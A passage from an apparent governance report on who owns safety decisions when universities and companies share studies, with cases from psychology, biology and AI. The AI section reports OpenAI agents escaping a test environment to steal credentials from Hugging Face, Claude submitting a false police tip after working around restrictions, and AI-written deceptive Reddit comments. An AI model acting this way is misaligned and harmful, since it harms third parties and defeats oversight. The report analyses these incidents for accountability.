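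Academic freedom is a good reason to keep the government from vetoing experiments, but a university can still decide who on its own staff must approve them. The AI Act's only general guidance for exempt research is a line in the preamble, reproduced by AI Act Explorer, that researchers should follow recognised ethical and professional standards. For the deception study, it would still be up to the university and the company to name someone who can apply those standards and refuse the release.

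## Cases from psychology and biology in which two institutions shared a study

Few joint projects leave a public record of who reviewed them. Four in psychology and biology did, because each caused a scandal that led to official letters, testimony to Parliament or a legal settlement. None was a study of AI, and only two centred on someone who worked for a university and also ran or part-owned a company. But in all four, outsiders later asked why one institution had left a decision to another.

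A scandal doesn't prove that nobody was responsible for a decision, because someone with the duty and the power to stop the work may have judged badly or broken a clear rule.

### Facebook and Cornell's experiment on users' moods

For one week in January 2012, Facebook hid some posts from the news feeds of 689,003 users. Some people saw fewer posts with positive words, others saw fewer with negative words, and comparison groups lost posts at random. People who saw fewer positive posts then used slightly fewer positive words, a drop of about one word in a thousand.

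The results appeared in June 2014 in *PNAS*, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences. Adam Kramer of Facebook wrote the paper with the Cornell professor Jeffrey Hancock and Jamie Guillory, who had been Hancock's doctoral student during the study. They counted users' acceptance of Facebook's data policy as informed consent. According to Bit by Bit's *Emotional Contagion*, the outcry that followed was about this thin consent and the lack of meaningful third-party ethical review.

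*Parsing The Facebook Study's Authorship and Review* (2014), by the law professor James Grimmelmann in The Laboratorium, reproduces Cornell's statement about its part in the study, along with the other parties' accounts. According to Cornell, Hancock and Guillory took part in initial discussions, analysed results and helped to write the paper, but collected no data and had no access to users' data. Facebook had conducted the research independently. The university's ethics board therefore concluded that Hancock was not directly engaged in human research and that it had nothing to review.

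The paper describes the division of labour differently, crediting all three authors with designing the research and Kramer alone with running the experiment and analysing the data. Author credits sometimes overstate contributions, so "designed" may mean little more than what Cornell called "initial discussions". But if Hancock and Guillory did help to plan the experiment, Cornell staff shaped a study that nobody at Cornell had assessed.

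Even then, the board may have applied the rules correctly. Under the federal guidance, designing an experiment doesn't normally make an institution "engaged" in research. VentureBeat's *Cornell University* (2014) reported that Michelle Meyer, a professor who writes about research ethics, agreed that federal policy did not require Cornell to review the study. According to *Everything we know about Facebook's secret mood manipulation experiment*, Facebook had already run the experiment before anyone consulted an ethics board. Cornell could still have kept its researchers away from the results, but it was too late to protect the users.

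*PNAS* was the last institution that could have refused the paper. Its policy required approval from the author's ethics board and informed consent from participants. Susan Fiske, who edited the paper, had been concerned about the ethics but understood from the authors that Cornell's board had approved the study as work on a "pre-existing dataset". Fiske, who had chaired an ethics board for a decade, decided that the journal should not second-guess Cornell's. In fact, Cornell's board had not approved the study, because it had decided that the study was outside its remit. Fiske also told a journalist that Facebook seemed to have reviewed the study "in some unspecified way". Kramer said that Facebook's internal review had come a long way since 2012, but didn't describe what it had involved then.

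The journal thus relied on Cornell, and Cornell relied on the fact that the experiment was Facebook's. *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* (Verma, 2014), a notice from the journal's editor-in-chief, warned readers about the paper without withdrawing it. Verma explained that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the Common Rule, and that the rule did not prevent the authors from using Facebook's data. The editors had thought it appropriate to publish, but Verma called it "a matter of concern" that Facebook might not have fully respected the principles of informed consent and the chance to opt out. Retraction Watch found the notice "a bit difficult to parse". It is hard to write clearly about a possible breach of a principle that no rule required anyone in particular to uphold.

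The journal corrected Guillory's affiliation, which had omitted Cornell, but did not retract the paper. Facebook appears to have tightened its dealings with academics. Aleksandr Kogan, a Cambridge psychologist who received data from the company in 2013, later told British MPs that the data had arrived by email with no signed agreement, and that Facebook began to formalise such collaborations after the outcry.

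Facebook had no duty to consider whether users should have a say, and no one there has described a person whose job that was. This weakens the argument that Facebook owned the decision and simply made a bad one, although it had the power to cancel the experiment and took much of the blame. Facebook could have created the duty for itself by hiring a commercial ethics board. An employee of one such board pointed out in a comment at Retraction Watch that these boards review studies for any client who pays.

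Bias is a weaker explanation. The result did suit Facebook, since it contradicted the theory that seeing other people's good news on social media makes us miserable. The authors also declared no conflict of interest, although one of them worked there. But the complaint was about how the researchers treated users, and would have been the same if the result had embarrassed the company.

A reviewer at Cornell might not have helped much either, because Facebook tests changes to its news feed all the time and might well have run this experiment without Hancock. No one was responsible for deciding whether the study should go ahead, and that person would have needed the power to stop Facebook from running it.

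### Aleksandr Kogan's two roles at Cambridge

Kogan used essentially the same app to collect Facebook data twice, first for his university laboratory and then for his own company. The university's ethics process covered only the first collection.

Most of what follows is Kogan's account, from the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Oral evidence* (2018), and he had his reputation to defend. Early in 2014 a Cambridge doctoral student introduced him to SCL, the parent company of the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. That spring Kogan founded Global Science Research (GSR) with Joseph Chancellor, a researcher in his laboratory, to work for SCL. They renamed the app, gave it commercial terms of service and stored the new data on separate servers.

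SCL paid for a survey that aimed to recruit about 200,000 people at $3 to $4 each. Respondents gave the app access to their own profiles and to information about their friends, an average of 200 to 300 per respondent. Kogan gathered profile information on 30 million people this way, according to Times Higher Education's *Cambridge response to Facebook data scandal ‘inadequate’* (2018). GSR made no money at this stage but got to keep the data, which Kogan hoped to use in academic research. SCL later paid GSR £230,000 for further work.

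Kogan told the MPs that the university had given ethics approval for all his academic studies. He had not asked anyone at Cambridge for permission to set up the company, which he first registered at his college address, and he knew of no requirement to ask. He said there was "no real mechanism" for submitting a commercial project, such as the deal with SCL, to the university's ethics committees.

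The University of Cambridge (2018) said that academics with business interests must satisfy it that they hold those interests in a personal capacity and have no conflict of interest. It had obtained assurances from Kogan that he had used no university facilities, and no data from his academic research, in his work for GSR. These are sensible checks for an employer, but they protect the university and would not reveal whether the friends of survey-takers had agreed to anything.

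In 2015 Kogan asked the psychology ethics committee for permission to use GSR's data in his academic research, and it refused. He appealed to the University Ethics Committee. A member of that committee later explained in *Don't blame Cambridge for Facebook's privacy crisis* (Light Blue Touchpaper, 2018) that it upheld the refusal because most of the data came from friends who had not consented. Kogan was preparing another application when Facebook told him to delete the data.

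This refusal makes the Kogan case unusually informative, because we can usually only guess what a reviewer would have decided if asked. The reviewers, who had the duty and the power to decide, looked at the data and objected to it, but only after GSR had supplied SCL. If their committee had also been responsible for staff companies that collect personal data, it would probably have raised the same objection in 2014.

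The refusal may not have kept the data out of Cambridge altogether. Kogan told the MPs that GSR had given the university an anonymised version under a data transfer agreement, and had shared predictions based on the data with a researcher in Toronto. DIGIT reported that Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), later found evidence of sharing with both universities. It isn't clear how the Cambridge transfer fits with the committee's decision.

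Cambridge also had an early chance to question the project. In 2014 John Rust, who led the university's Psychometrics Centre, complained to the university about Kogan's plans, and SCL wrote to the university in June to defend him. Kogan said the dispute was over money, because the centre expected $500,000 for its part in the project and he had offered $100,000. If so, the university's lawyers were handling that dispute around the time GSR was starting to collect the data. A complaint about payment wouldn't necessarily lead anyone to ask about consent, but people who could have asked now knew about the project.

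David Stillwell, one of Kogan's colleagues, owned another large set of Facebook data and decided without a committee what to do with it. According to Kogan, Stillwell declined to sell it to SCL because he had told the participants that it was for academic work.

When the story became a scandal in 2018, Facebook and Cambridge each pointed to the other. Mark Zuckerberg told the US Senate that Facebook needed to find out "whether there was something bad going on in Cambridge University overall". The university replied that its researchers had published such work since 2013, including a study that Kogan wrote with two Facebook employees. It had asked Facebook for evidence against Kogan and received no response. Kogan said that GSR's terms, which allowed it to sell the data, were linked to Facebook's platform for at least a year and a half before anyone at Facebook objected.

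The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) investigated both institutions and, in its *Investigation into the use of data analytics in political campaigns* (2018), announced a £500,000 fine for Facebook, the maximum under the law at the time. It took no enforcement action against Cambridge because the university was not a relevant "data controller", meaning whoever decides how and why to use personal data. But it audited the Psychometrics Centre and made 42 recommendations. The university had deliberately left research data off its register of information assets and had too little oversight of the personal equipment that students and researchers used.

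The ICO also doubted that universities kept academic studies and academics' companies far enough apart, when the two could share data, premises and students. It suspected that such problems were widespread. It found that universities had established ways to deal with research ethics, but apparently nothing similar for data protection. Universities UK, which represents the sector, agreed to set up a working group that would also cover what academics do in a private capacity.

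There is a good case that Kogan was responsible for the decision to collect the data. He and Chancellor were GSR's directors, and could have refused the work or asked for better consent. The terms of service described research on psychology and online behaviour and did not mention politics. Kogan told the MPs that he had accepted them from Christopher Wylie, his contact at SCL, without hiring a lawyer, and that he should have been more critical. He also conceded that his actions were inconsistent with the wording of Facebook's developer policy, but denied breaking it because he didn't believe Facebook treated it as a real policy. He stood to receive a huge dataset for the work, which gave him a motive not to read the terms too closely.

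That explains only the failure at the company, where someone with a conflict of interest made a decision badly. At Cambridge, no one seems to have had the job of deciding whether a lecturer should run a project like Kogan's in his spare time, so apparently no one decided.

### Jesse Gelsinger and the gene therapy trial at Penn

At least four bodies could have stopped the trial in which Jesse Gelsinger died, and all of them approved it. They were the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), an advisory committee on genetic research at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), and the ethics boards of the University of Pennsylvania's medical centre and the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia.

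James Wilson directed Penn's Institute for Human Gene Therapy and had co-founded Genovo, a company with the right to market his discoveries. By 1999 Genovo was giving the institute more than $4 million a year. Steinbrook reports in *The Gelsinger Case* that Wilson and his immediate family held 30% of the company and the university held 3.2%, so the university also had a conflict of interest.

Penn's conflict-of-interest committee examined Wilson's arrangement with Genovo in detail in 1995, and its members asked how he could make unbiased decisions that might affect the company. The draft minutes of one meeting also include the question of how Wilson and the university could avoid liability if a patient died, which the final version omits. The committee let Wilson keep his Genovo shares on condition that they carried no votes and that he stayed off the company's scientific advisory board.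 These conditions reduced his control over Genovo but did little to limit his control over research in which Genovo had an interest. He became the trial's sponsor and was closely involved in its design, the animal tests and the analysis.

The trial tested how much of an engineered virus people could safely receive, and the researchers did not expect participants to benefit. The virus carried a working copy of a gene for a liver enzyme. Gelsinger was 18 and had a mild deficiency of that enzyme, which he controlled with diet and drugs. On September 13, 1999, the team gave him the highest dose in the study. He died four days later of a massive immune reaction.

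The NIH committee approved the trial by 12 votes to 1, with 4 abstentions, after members questioned the use of patients with mild disease and the plan to infuse the virus directly into the liver's blood supply. The researchers agreed to the committee's condition that they infuse it into the general bloodstream instead. The FDA later asked them to reverse this change, reasoning that the virus would end up in the liver anyway, and nobody told the NIH committee. The two reviewers coordinated poorly, but the FDA was still responsible for the decision, since it had considered the question and given a reason for its answer.

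After the death, regulators found that the team had repeatedly departed from the protocol, the written plan for the trial:

- Gelsinger's liver was working below the minimum level for taking part on the day of the infusion.
- Earlier participants had suffered liver reactions severe enough that the protocol required a pause, but the team carried on and did not report them to the FDA immediately.
- The FDA did not promptly learn of animal tests that suggested a significant risk, and the consent form did not mention that monkeys had died after higher doses.

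The US Justice Department also alleged that the researchers and their institutions had misrepresented clinical findings to the FDA, the NIH and the ethics boards. If that is true, the boards failed because they lacked the facts, not because each relied on the others. They had both the duty and the power to stop the trial.

Wilson told the FDA that he had delegated much of the recruitment and management of participants. In 2002 the agency replied that, as the clinical investigator, "you were responsible for all aspects of the study". Subjects in Bartling and Fischbacher's laboratory experiment mostly did not punish people who delegated an unfair choice, but the FDA had Wilson's signed agreement to follow the rules.

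Penn and the Children's National Medical Center in Washington, whose staff had also worked on the trial, each paid the government just over $500,000 in 2005. University of Pennsylvania Almanac's *U.S. Settles Case of Gene Therapy Study That Ended With Teen’s Death* (2005) reproduces the terms. Wilson could not sponsor an FDA-regulated trial for five years and had to write an article on what he had learned. Neither the institutions nor the investigators admitted the allegations. Penn maintained that no one could have foreseen the death, and Wilson maintained that money had played no role in any clinical decision. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Looking back, years after Penn gene-therapy death* (2009) reports that he called the article "a 6,000-word apology" but still argued in it that the fatal reaction was unforeseeable.

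Wilson has a point that the reaction was hard to predict. The monkeys that became gravely ill had received about 15 times Gelsinger's dose relative to body weight, and monkeys on his dose had only minor liver problems. But protocols set stopping rules because researchers can't foresee everything. If the team had paused when earlier participants' livers reacted, as the protocol required, Gelsinger might never have had the infusion.

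The evidence that rules were broken is much stronger than the evidence that Wilson's 30% stake made him reluctant to pause the trial. The stake was large, and the failures all helped to keep the trial going, but late reporting was common in gene therapy. When the NIH and the FDA reminded researchers of their obligations after Gelsinger's death, the NIH soon received nearly 700 reports of adverse events, some of them about earlier deaths. Isolating the effect of Wilson's shares would require comparing how promptly researchers with and without such stakes had reported.

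Penn first stopped the institute's clinical trials and then closed it. The university office that staffs the ethics boards grew from 5 full-time employees to 23, and Penn, among others, tightened its conflict-of-interest rules. Penn also rewrote its procedures to clarify what sponsors and investigators were each responsible for. An outside panel appointed by the university's president went further, advising that holding equity in a company while testing its treatment may be unwise even if the equity has no effect at all. The panel thought investments in computer technology were different because they involved no responsibility for patients.

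### Boston University and its federal funder

In October 2022, a Boston University team led by Mohsan Saeed posted a preprint about a coronavirus it had made by putting the spike protein of the Omicron variant onto the original strain. The team wanted to know why Omicron caused milder disease. The two institutions in this case were the university and the federal agency whose grants its researchers held, with no company involved. They disagreed over whether the university should have consulted the agency first.

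The university's biosafety committee, which includes scientists and local residents, and Boston's Public Health Commission had both approved the work, according to Boston University's *NEIDL researchers refute UK article about COVID strain*. Either body could presumably have refused. Offord reported in *US Agency to Look into Project on Modified Coronavirus* that the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), the part of the NIH that funds such research, did not know the team was working with a hybrid virus.

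The preprint nevertheless acknowledged several NIH grants. NIH (2022) wrote to the university on October 20, six days after the preprint appeared, quoting those acknowledgements and the policy on when researchers must credit federal money. If the grants supported the experiment, the university had a weaker case for not consulting the agency.

Ronald Corley, the laboratory's director, gave the university's position in Branswell's *BU lab wasn’t required to clear potentially controversial study with NIH* (2022), saying that it did not have to clear the research with the NIH because it had paid for the work itself. He conceded to the same outlet that "it is a murky world". The university's first public statement, quoted in GBH's *Boston University defends COVID-19 research, calling criticism inaccurate* (2022), said the team had credited NIAID because NIAID money had helped to develop tools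 for the research. The university did not believe that funding for tools obliged it to report.

Boston University (2022) formally replied to the NIH that the authors should not have cited three of the five grants, because the experiment did not arise from them or fall within their scope. It said the authors were right to credit the other two, which had paid for instruments, but should have identified them as equipment awards. One of the three grants was for studying a different coronavirus protein, though the team had used some of the money to build a system for engineering the virus.

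So the two sides differed over the fairly narrow question of whether a funder that pays for a tool has a say in what researchers later do with it. If it does, a grant for a microscope could give the NIH a veto over every study that uses it. But if it doesn't, a university can use federal money to build the means of making new viruses, then pay for the riskiest experiment itself and avoid federal review. The university also had an interest in the answer, because it was in effect deciding whether somebody else could review its work.

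The other dispute was over whether the team had made a virus more dangerous, and the answer depended on which parent virus the hybrid was compared with. The university denied having done so, and it was correct if the comparison was with the original virus, which killed all of a strain of especially sensitive mice, while the hybrid killed 80%. But Achenbach (2023) pointed out in *Lab-leak fears are putting virologists under scrutiny* that the hybrid was still much deadlier in these mice than Omicron.

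Independent observers mostly blamed the rules. Gillum and Vogel (2022) wrote that both agencies and research institutions were struggling to interpret the federal guidance. Zimmer wrote in *Lab Manipulations of Covid Virus Fall Under Murky Government Rules* that the NIH rebuked the university for not seeking permission, but that the policy was ambiguous. Some scientists wanted clearer rules but feared that these rules would slow routine experiments. The virologist Robert Garry told Zimmer and Mueller (2022) that researchers needed to know which forms to complete so they could get on with their work.

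The university promised to correct the paper's funding citations, as The Brink's *BU Responds to NIH Funding Clarification Request after False Stories* reported. The NIH does not appear to have published a final ruling on whether the university should have consulted it.

Two bodies in Boston had considered the experiment and approved it, so the decision had owners, even if it doesn't look that way from Washington. They may have been wrong, or too close to the laboratory, but neither had assumed that the NIH would do its job for it. The problem was instead that it was unclear whether a third reviewer also had a right to be involved, which is worth settling before the next such experiment.

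### Why the cases can't show how often this happens

These cases don't show how often joint studies go wrong, because a joint study that goes well doesn't lead to a parliamentary hearing. When Gelsinger died, more than 4,000 people had taken part in gene therapy studies, and researchers had registered 372 trials with the NIH. His was the first death directly attributed to the treatment. Penn alone had more than 3,900 research projects on human subjects under way in 2000, and few people outside the university would have heard of most of them.

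Scandals alone can't show whether a missing decision owner makes harm more likely. Suppose 1,000 joint studies led to four scandals, two of them in studies without a decision owner. If 100 of the 1,000 studies lacked an owner, the scandal rate was 2% without one and about 0.2% with one, a ninefold difference. If 500 lacked an owner, the rate was 0.4% in both groups. Because the same four scandals fit both situations, someone would also have to count how many studies without scandals had a decision owner.

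Not all the studies that attracted little attention were well run. The nearly 700 late reports show that problems across a whole field can go unnoticed until a death makes people look. Publicity also depends on things that have little to do with who approved what. Kogan told the MPs that thousands of others had mined Facebook in the same way, and that he was just the unlucky one with a link to Donald Trump's campaign. He has an interest in believing this, but the ICO also suspected that the problems were widespread, which gives his claim some support. Facebook's mood experiment became notorious because the researchers published it. A company that runs a similar test and keeps the results to itself is unlikely to appear in any collection of cases.

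Hindsight also distorts investigations. After something goes wrong, investigators can nearly always find someone who might have asked one more question, but they rarely check whether anyone asked it in projects that went well.

The cases can show that a particular failure is possible and how it happened. The table sorts them by the failure that best fits the documents.

| Case | Who could have stopped the work | Best fit | Main reason for doubt |
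|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Cornell | Facebook | Missing ownership | Facebook had the power to cancel the test, so one could call it an owner that judged badly |
| Kogan | Kogan and Chancellor at GSR; SCL; Facebook | Both: bias at the company, missing ownership at the university | Cambridge might have had no power over a private company even if someone there had asked |
| Gelsinger | Wilson, the FDA, the NIH committee and two ethics boards | Bias, alongside broken rules | Late reporting was common in the field, so the shares may not have mattered |
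| Boston University | The university's biosafety committee and the city's health commission | Neither | The NIH's right to review the work was never clear |

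## Cases from AI research

None of the best-documented AI cases clearly shows a university and a company each leaving a safety decision to the other. In one, many of the mathematicians who wrote a mathematics test didn't know that a company had paid for it. In two others, professors who help oversee AI companies have ties that are public but awkward. In three more, outsiders were deceived or harmed, but a single institution was in charge each time.

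### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI models. Epoch AI, a non-profit research group, announced it in November 2024, and more than 60 mathematicians contributed problems. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, OpenAI's role in funding the test became public only in December, when the company announced that its o3 model had set a record on it.

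Epoch AI later explained in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had access to the solutions to all but 50. Epoch could test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the questions and answers to anyone else.

Epoch also needed permission to tell the public that OpenAI was involved. It asked before the November announcement but got an answer only in time for the o3 results. Even then, Epoch didn't mention who owned the problems or who could see the solutions. The contract had always allowed Epoch to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, but Epoch admits that many of them didn't know. An Epoch contractor wrote in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* that some of the paper's named authors probably didn't know either. The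 contractor believed most contributors thought the questions would stay private and only Epoch would run the test. Some might have refused to help if they had known their work could be useful to a company building more capable models.

Responsibility for disclosure was therefore split between OpenAI, which controlled the public announcement, and Epoch, which controlled what it told the contributors. Epoch accepted that it should have been more open and contacted the mathematicians individually. It promised to tell future contributors about funding and data access before they took part, and to publish the same information about each benchmark from the outset. Epoch also lists its larger donations, such as $22.7 million from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving in October 2026. The list is useful, but mathematicians can't learn from it who will own the problems they write.

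If OpenAI had trained o3 on the solutions, the record would overstate the model's ability. There is no public evidence that it did, and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch said at the time that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to. The 50 withheld solutions allow a partial check, because a model that had memorised answers should do better on the other 250 problems. But 50 is a small number. Suppose a model can really solve a quarter of the problems in both sets. The standard error of the gap between its two scores is:

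√(0.25 × 0.75 / 50 + 0.25 × 0.75 / 250) ≈ 0.067, or 6.7 percentage points

A gap of less than about 13 points could plausibly be due to chance, so a modest amount of cheating could go unnoticed. OpenAI also receives the text of the 50 problems and could in principle pay mathematicians to solve them.

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues recommend in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) that governments and charities pay for testing outside the leading AI companies, and name Epoch among the organisations that already do some of it. Epoch built FrontierMath as an outside organisation, but OpenAI owned the questions. This is a clear example of an undisclosed tie, though not of a missing safety decision, since the test itself put nobody in danger.

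### Zico Kolter's three roles

Zico Kolter heads Carnegie Mellon's machine learning department and chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. He also co-founded and is chief scientist of Gray Swan AI, which tests AI models and sells protection against attacks on them.

OpenAI's safety committee has gained power since Kolter joined it. According to OpenAI (2024), the committee's job in August 2024 was to make recommendations, and its members included the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. Fortune (2025) reported that by late 2025 it was a four-person panel that could halt a release. Kolter said its concerns went well beyond existential risks to all the safety and security problems that widely used AI systems raise.

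The most reliable descriptions of that power come from two state attorneys general, who reviewed OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025. The restructuring left a non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, in control of the company that builds the models, and the committee belongs to the non-profit. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the committee can require safety measures, including halting a release, even if a model passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds. Under the agreement OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025), the committee will also have a contractual right of approval over the company's actions on safety and security. The non-profit must notify the state before materially changing the committee's authority.

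Officially, the committee is responsible for the decision to release a model, and it has used its power. Kolter testified in the *Musk v. Altman* trial in May 2026 that the committee had formally requested two delays, had caused others by asking for more information, and had met no resistance. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that opposed the restructuring, accepts this as evidence that OpenAI is keeping that part of the agreement. The public doesn't know which models the committee delayed or why.

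The rules on conflicts of interest are much vaguer. Under the California agreement, the company's charter requires safety decisions to consider only OpenAI's mission, not stockholders' profits "or any other interest". Read literally, that rules out Gray Swan's interests too, but the agreement has no procedure for checking. It also promises "robust" conflict-of-interest policies, but OpenAI has not disclosed their details, according to Not For Private Gain. The agreement does not require Kolter to step aside when a decision involves Gray Swan.

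The attorneys general kept the committee's chair off the company's board to make the chair more independent of it. This probably helps, but it also means that two of the agreement's more specific rules don't apply to Kolter. One requires most members of the company's board to have no relationship that could compromise their judgement, and the other requires anyone who sits on both boards to take annual training on their duties.

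OpenAI has published a recusal for another committee member, Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who advises the US government's AI testing centre and joined the committee in September 2026. The OpenAI Foundation announced that "as a Senior Technical Advisor" he would recuse himself from all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations. This must refer to his government job, since otherwise he could do little on the committee. The public can see from this one sentence which decisions he will stay out of. OpenAI does not appear to have published anything similar about Kolter and Gray Swan, though they may have a private arrangement.

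OpenAI has good reason to publish one, because Kolter may have to judge whether OpenAI has tested a model well enough when his own company, Gray Swan, supplied some of the tests. *Gray Swan, The AI Security Company Trusted by Every Major Frontier Lab* (Link, 2026) announced that the company had raised $40 million and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta use its platform. Eleven recent system cards, the reports that developers publish about a model and its testing, cite Gray Swan's work.

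It is harder to say which way the money would push him. Gray Swan could lose a prestigious customer if he annoyed OpenAI, which is a reason to be lenient. But a strict reviewer creates demand for the kind of protection Gray Swan sells. The company also works for OpenAI's rivals, who gain when OpenAI delays a model. Latent Space noted that Anthropic's model card for Mythos cites Gray Swan too. None of this establishes bias, and no public evidence suggests that the tie has changed a decision.

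Kolter has not hidden his outside work. When he joined the board, Carnegie Mellon University and OpenAI both mentioned Gray Swan and his post as chief expert at Bosch. But OpenAI described him only as Gray Swan's chief technical adviser and didn't say that he had co-founded it. The omission matters because a founder is more likely than an adviser to own a substantial share of the company. Even a critical reader can overlook the connection. Not For Private Gain counted six of the foundation's ten directors as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market, but did not include Kolter.

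The case for appointing him anyway is that few people know as much about how safeguards fail. In 2023 his team showed that the search for ways past a language model's safeguards could be automated. The clients in Orr and Davis's interviews had the power to decide but often didn't understand the technology. Likewise, a committee without a specialist could halt a release but might not recognise when it should.

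In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) gave a similar reason. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, and that he hoped to offer the committee his expertise. He put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years, but stressed that these estimates were subjective. If he is even roughly right, staffing the committee only with people who have never worked with the industry would be reckless.

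However, OpenAI can use Kolter's expertise and still manage the conflict. He could explain to the others what Gray Swan's tests measure, then leave the room when they decide whether those tests are adequate. Before September 2026, his absence would have left the committee without its leading safety specialist for some of its hardest decisions, but Christiano can now take his place.

Kolter's limited time may be a bigger problem than his financial interests. He runs a department, helps to lead a growing company and chairs the committee. Its other members are part-time too, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that OpenAI's non-profit employs anyone to help them oversee the company.

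### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's models escaped from a closed test environment in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Not For Private Gain, which draws largely on OpenAI's own reports, states that about 700 agents took part. The agents stole internal credentials and copied several private code repositories.

OpenAI's staff had warnings. On June 27 they linked suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on July 4, and OpenAI patched it and resumed its cyber evaluations on July 7. The company took a week to realise that its models were behind the attack, and did so only after Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

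This is the most serious harm among these cases. Somebody at OpenAI considered stopping the test and wrongly decided not to. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the Safety and Security Committee had heard about the earlier warnings. Its authority covers the development of models as well as their release, so it could arguably have intervened. The staff may have assumed the committee was content with how they ran such tests, while the committee may have assumed the staff would report anything serious. If so, responsibility for the decision was unclear between two groups that OpenAI's agreements were meant to connect. It is equally possible that the committee knew and agreed with the staff. OpenAI has said that the committee will oversee the investigation, which might settle the question if OpenAI publishes what the committee knew.

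Either way, the gap would be between a company and the non-profit that controls it. No public information connects the attack with Kolter's post at Carnegie Mellon.

### Christopher Stubbs and Anthropic's trust

Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist, joined Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust in October 2026. The trust can appoint a majority of the company's board and advises its leaders on the risks and social effects of AI. Less than three weeks earlier, Harvard had announced that he was stepping down as senior adviser on generative AI to its Faculty of Arts and Sciences. In that job he had helped the faculty get access to leading AI models, including Anthropic's Claude, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026).

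The timing doesn't show that he favoured Anthropic, although it looks bad. He also helped to obtain other companies' models, and Claude would have been an obvious choice for any university. The important question is when he and Anthropic began to discuss the trust. Talks that started in September can't have influenced a deal that the *Crimson* had reported in April, but Harvard should have known about any that started before the deal. Neither side appears to have given a date, and Stubbs referred the newspaper's questions to Anthropic.

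He also remains on the faculty's committee on generative AI. If the committee compares Claude with a competitor's model, he will be judging a product of the company he helps oversee. Harvard could ask him to sit out those discussions, but the *Crimson* does not mention any such arrangement.

His successor as adviser, Douglas Finkbeiner, also had ties to Anthropic, having spent the previous year on leave working with the company. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a member of Harvard's highest governing body, served on the trust from January to August 2026 and then became Anthropic's global affairs officer. The university is also spending more on AI. Of the $150 million that its president announced for research in September, $50 million will go to university-wide research priorities and computing, including wider access to commercial models. Anthropic could gain from that money, so people who advise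 Harvard on how to spend it should at least declare whether they work with the company.

These concerns are about purchasing and influence. As a trustee, Stubbs can choose directors and give advice but cannot veto an experiment. The *Crimson* reports no harm and no risky study that Harvard and Anthropic each expected the other to review.

### The University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used AI to write more than 1,700 comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. They wanted to find out how well AI could change people's minds. Some of their accounts posed as people such as a rape survivor and a trauma counsellor. The users didn't know they were arguing with a machine or taking part in a study, and the forum's moderators learned of the study only after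 the researchers had finished.

An ethics committee had reviewed the plan in 2024. The university told reporters that the committee had called the study exceptionally challenging and had advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules. The researchers disregarded at least the last piece of advice, because the forum required people to disclose AI-written comments and they did not. They could do so because the committee's opinion was not binding. The moderators reported that the researchers also changed the design during the experiment, tailoring arguments to each user's inferred personal characteristics, without consulting the committee again first.

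Cornell's board decided it had nothing to review in Facebook's mood experiment. Zurich's committee did review the Reddit study and anticipated the main objections, but had no power to reject it. The university held the researchers responsible for carrying out the project, which made them the decision owner. This made responsibility clear but gave the users little protection, because the researchers who could stop the experiment also most wanted its results.

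The university formally warned the lead researcher and said its committee would review such studies more strictly. The researchers decided not to publish. They and the university had described the risks as minimal, and nobody has documented a lasting injury to a user. Deceiving the users was still wrong, because they never had a chance to refuse.

### Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police

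In July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by government agencies. In most cases it had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. The tip was marked as spam, so it probably wasted little police time. A more convincing tip might have sent detectives after an innocent person.

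This case resembles the website study, except that no university was involved. Anthropic supplied the model, controlled its access to the internet, and had no partner that could have taken charge of the risks. But putting one organization in charge of the risks doesn't help much if it can't see what the agent is doing. The company took about two months to detect and report the tip, a delay that the police called "unacceptable", as Fortune reported in October 2026.

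Anthropic has since suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This removes the immediate danger but makes the tests less realistic. The police who received the false tip had no obvious way to know whom to call. If Anthropic restores access, it could have its agents identify themselves and leave a contact address whenever they submit a form.

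## Whether disclosure changes judgement: experiments and a dispute among philosophers

In the malware study, a professor on a company's payroll counts forty borderline answers as harmless. If the paper declares the salary, readers can give its conclusion less weight, and the journal's editor can ask someone else to score the answers. Having to declare the salary might also discourage the professor from taking the company job. These benefits depend on authors reporting their ties, and more than half of the social media papers with company ties did not reveal them. Experimenters have also tested the effects of complete and accurate disclosure.

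### Advisers who disclose a conflict

Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore published the best-known result in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). About 150 students took part, some as estimators and others as advisers. The estimators saw a jar of coins briefly from a distance and earned more the closer they came to guessing the coins' value. The advisers could study the jar up close and suggested what the estimators should guess. One group of advisers earned more if the estimator was accurate. The rest earned more if the estimator guessed high, and only some of their estimators learned about this incentive.

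| What the adviser's pay rewarded | Average advice | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate guesses | $16 | $14 |
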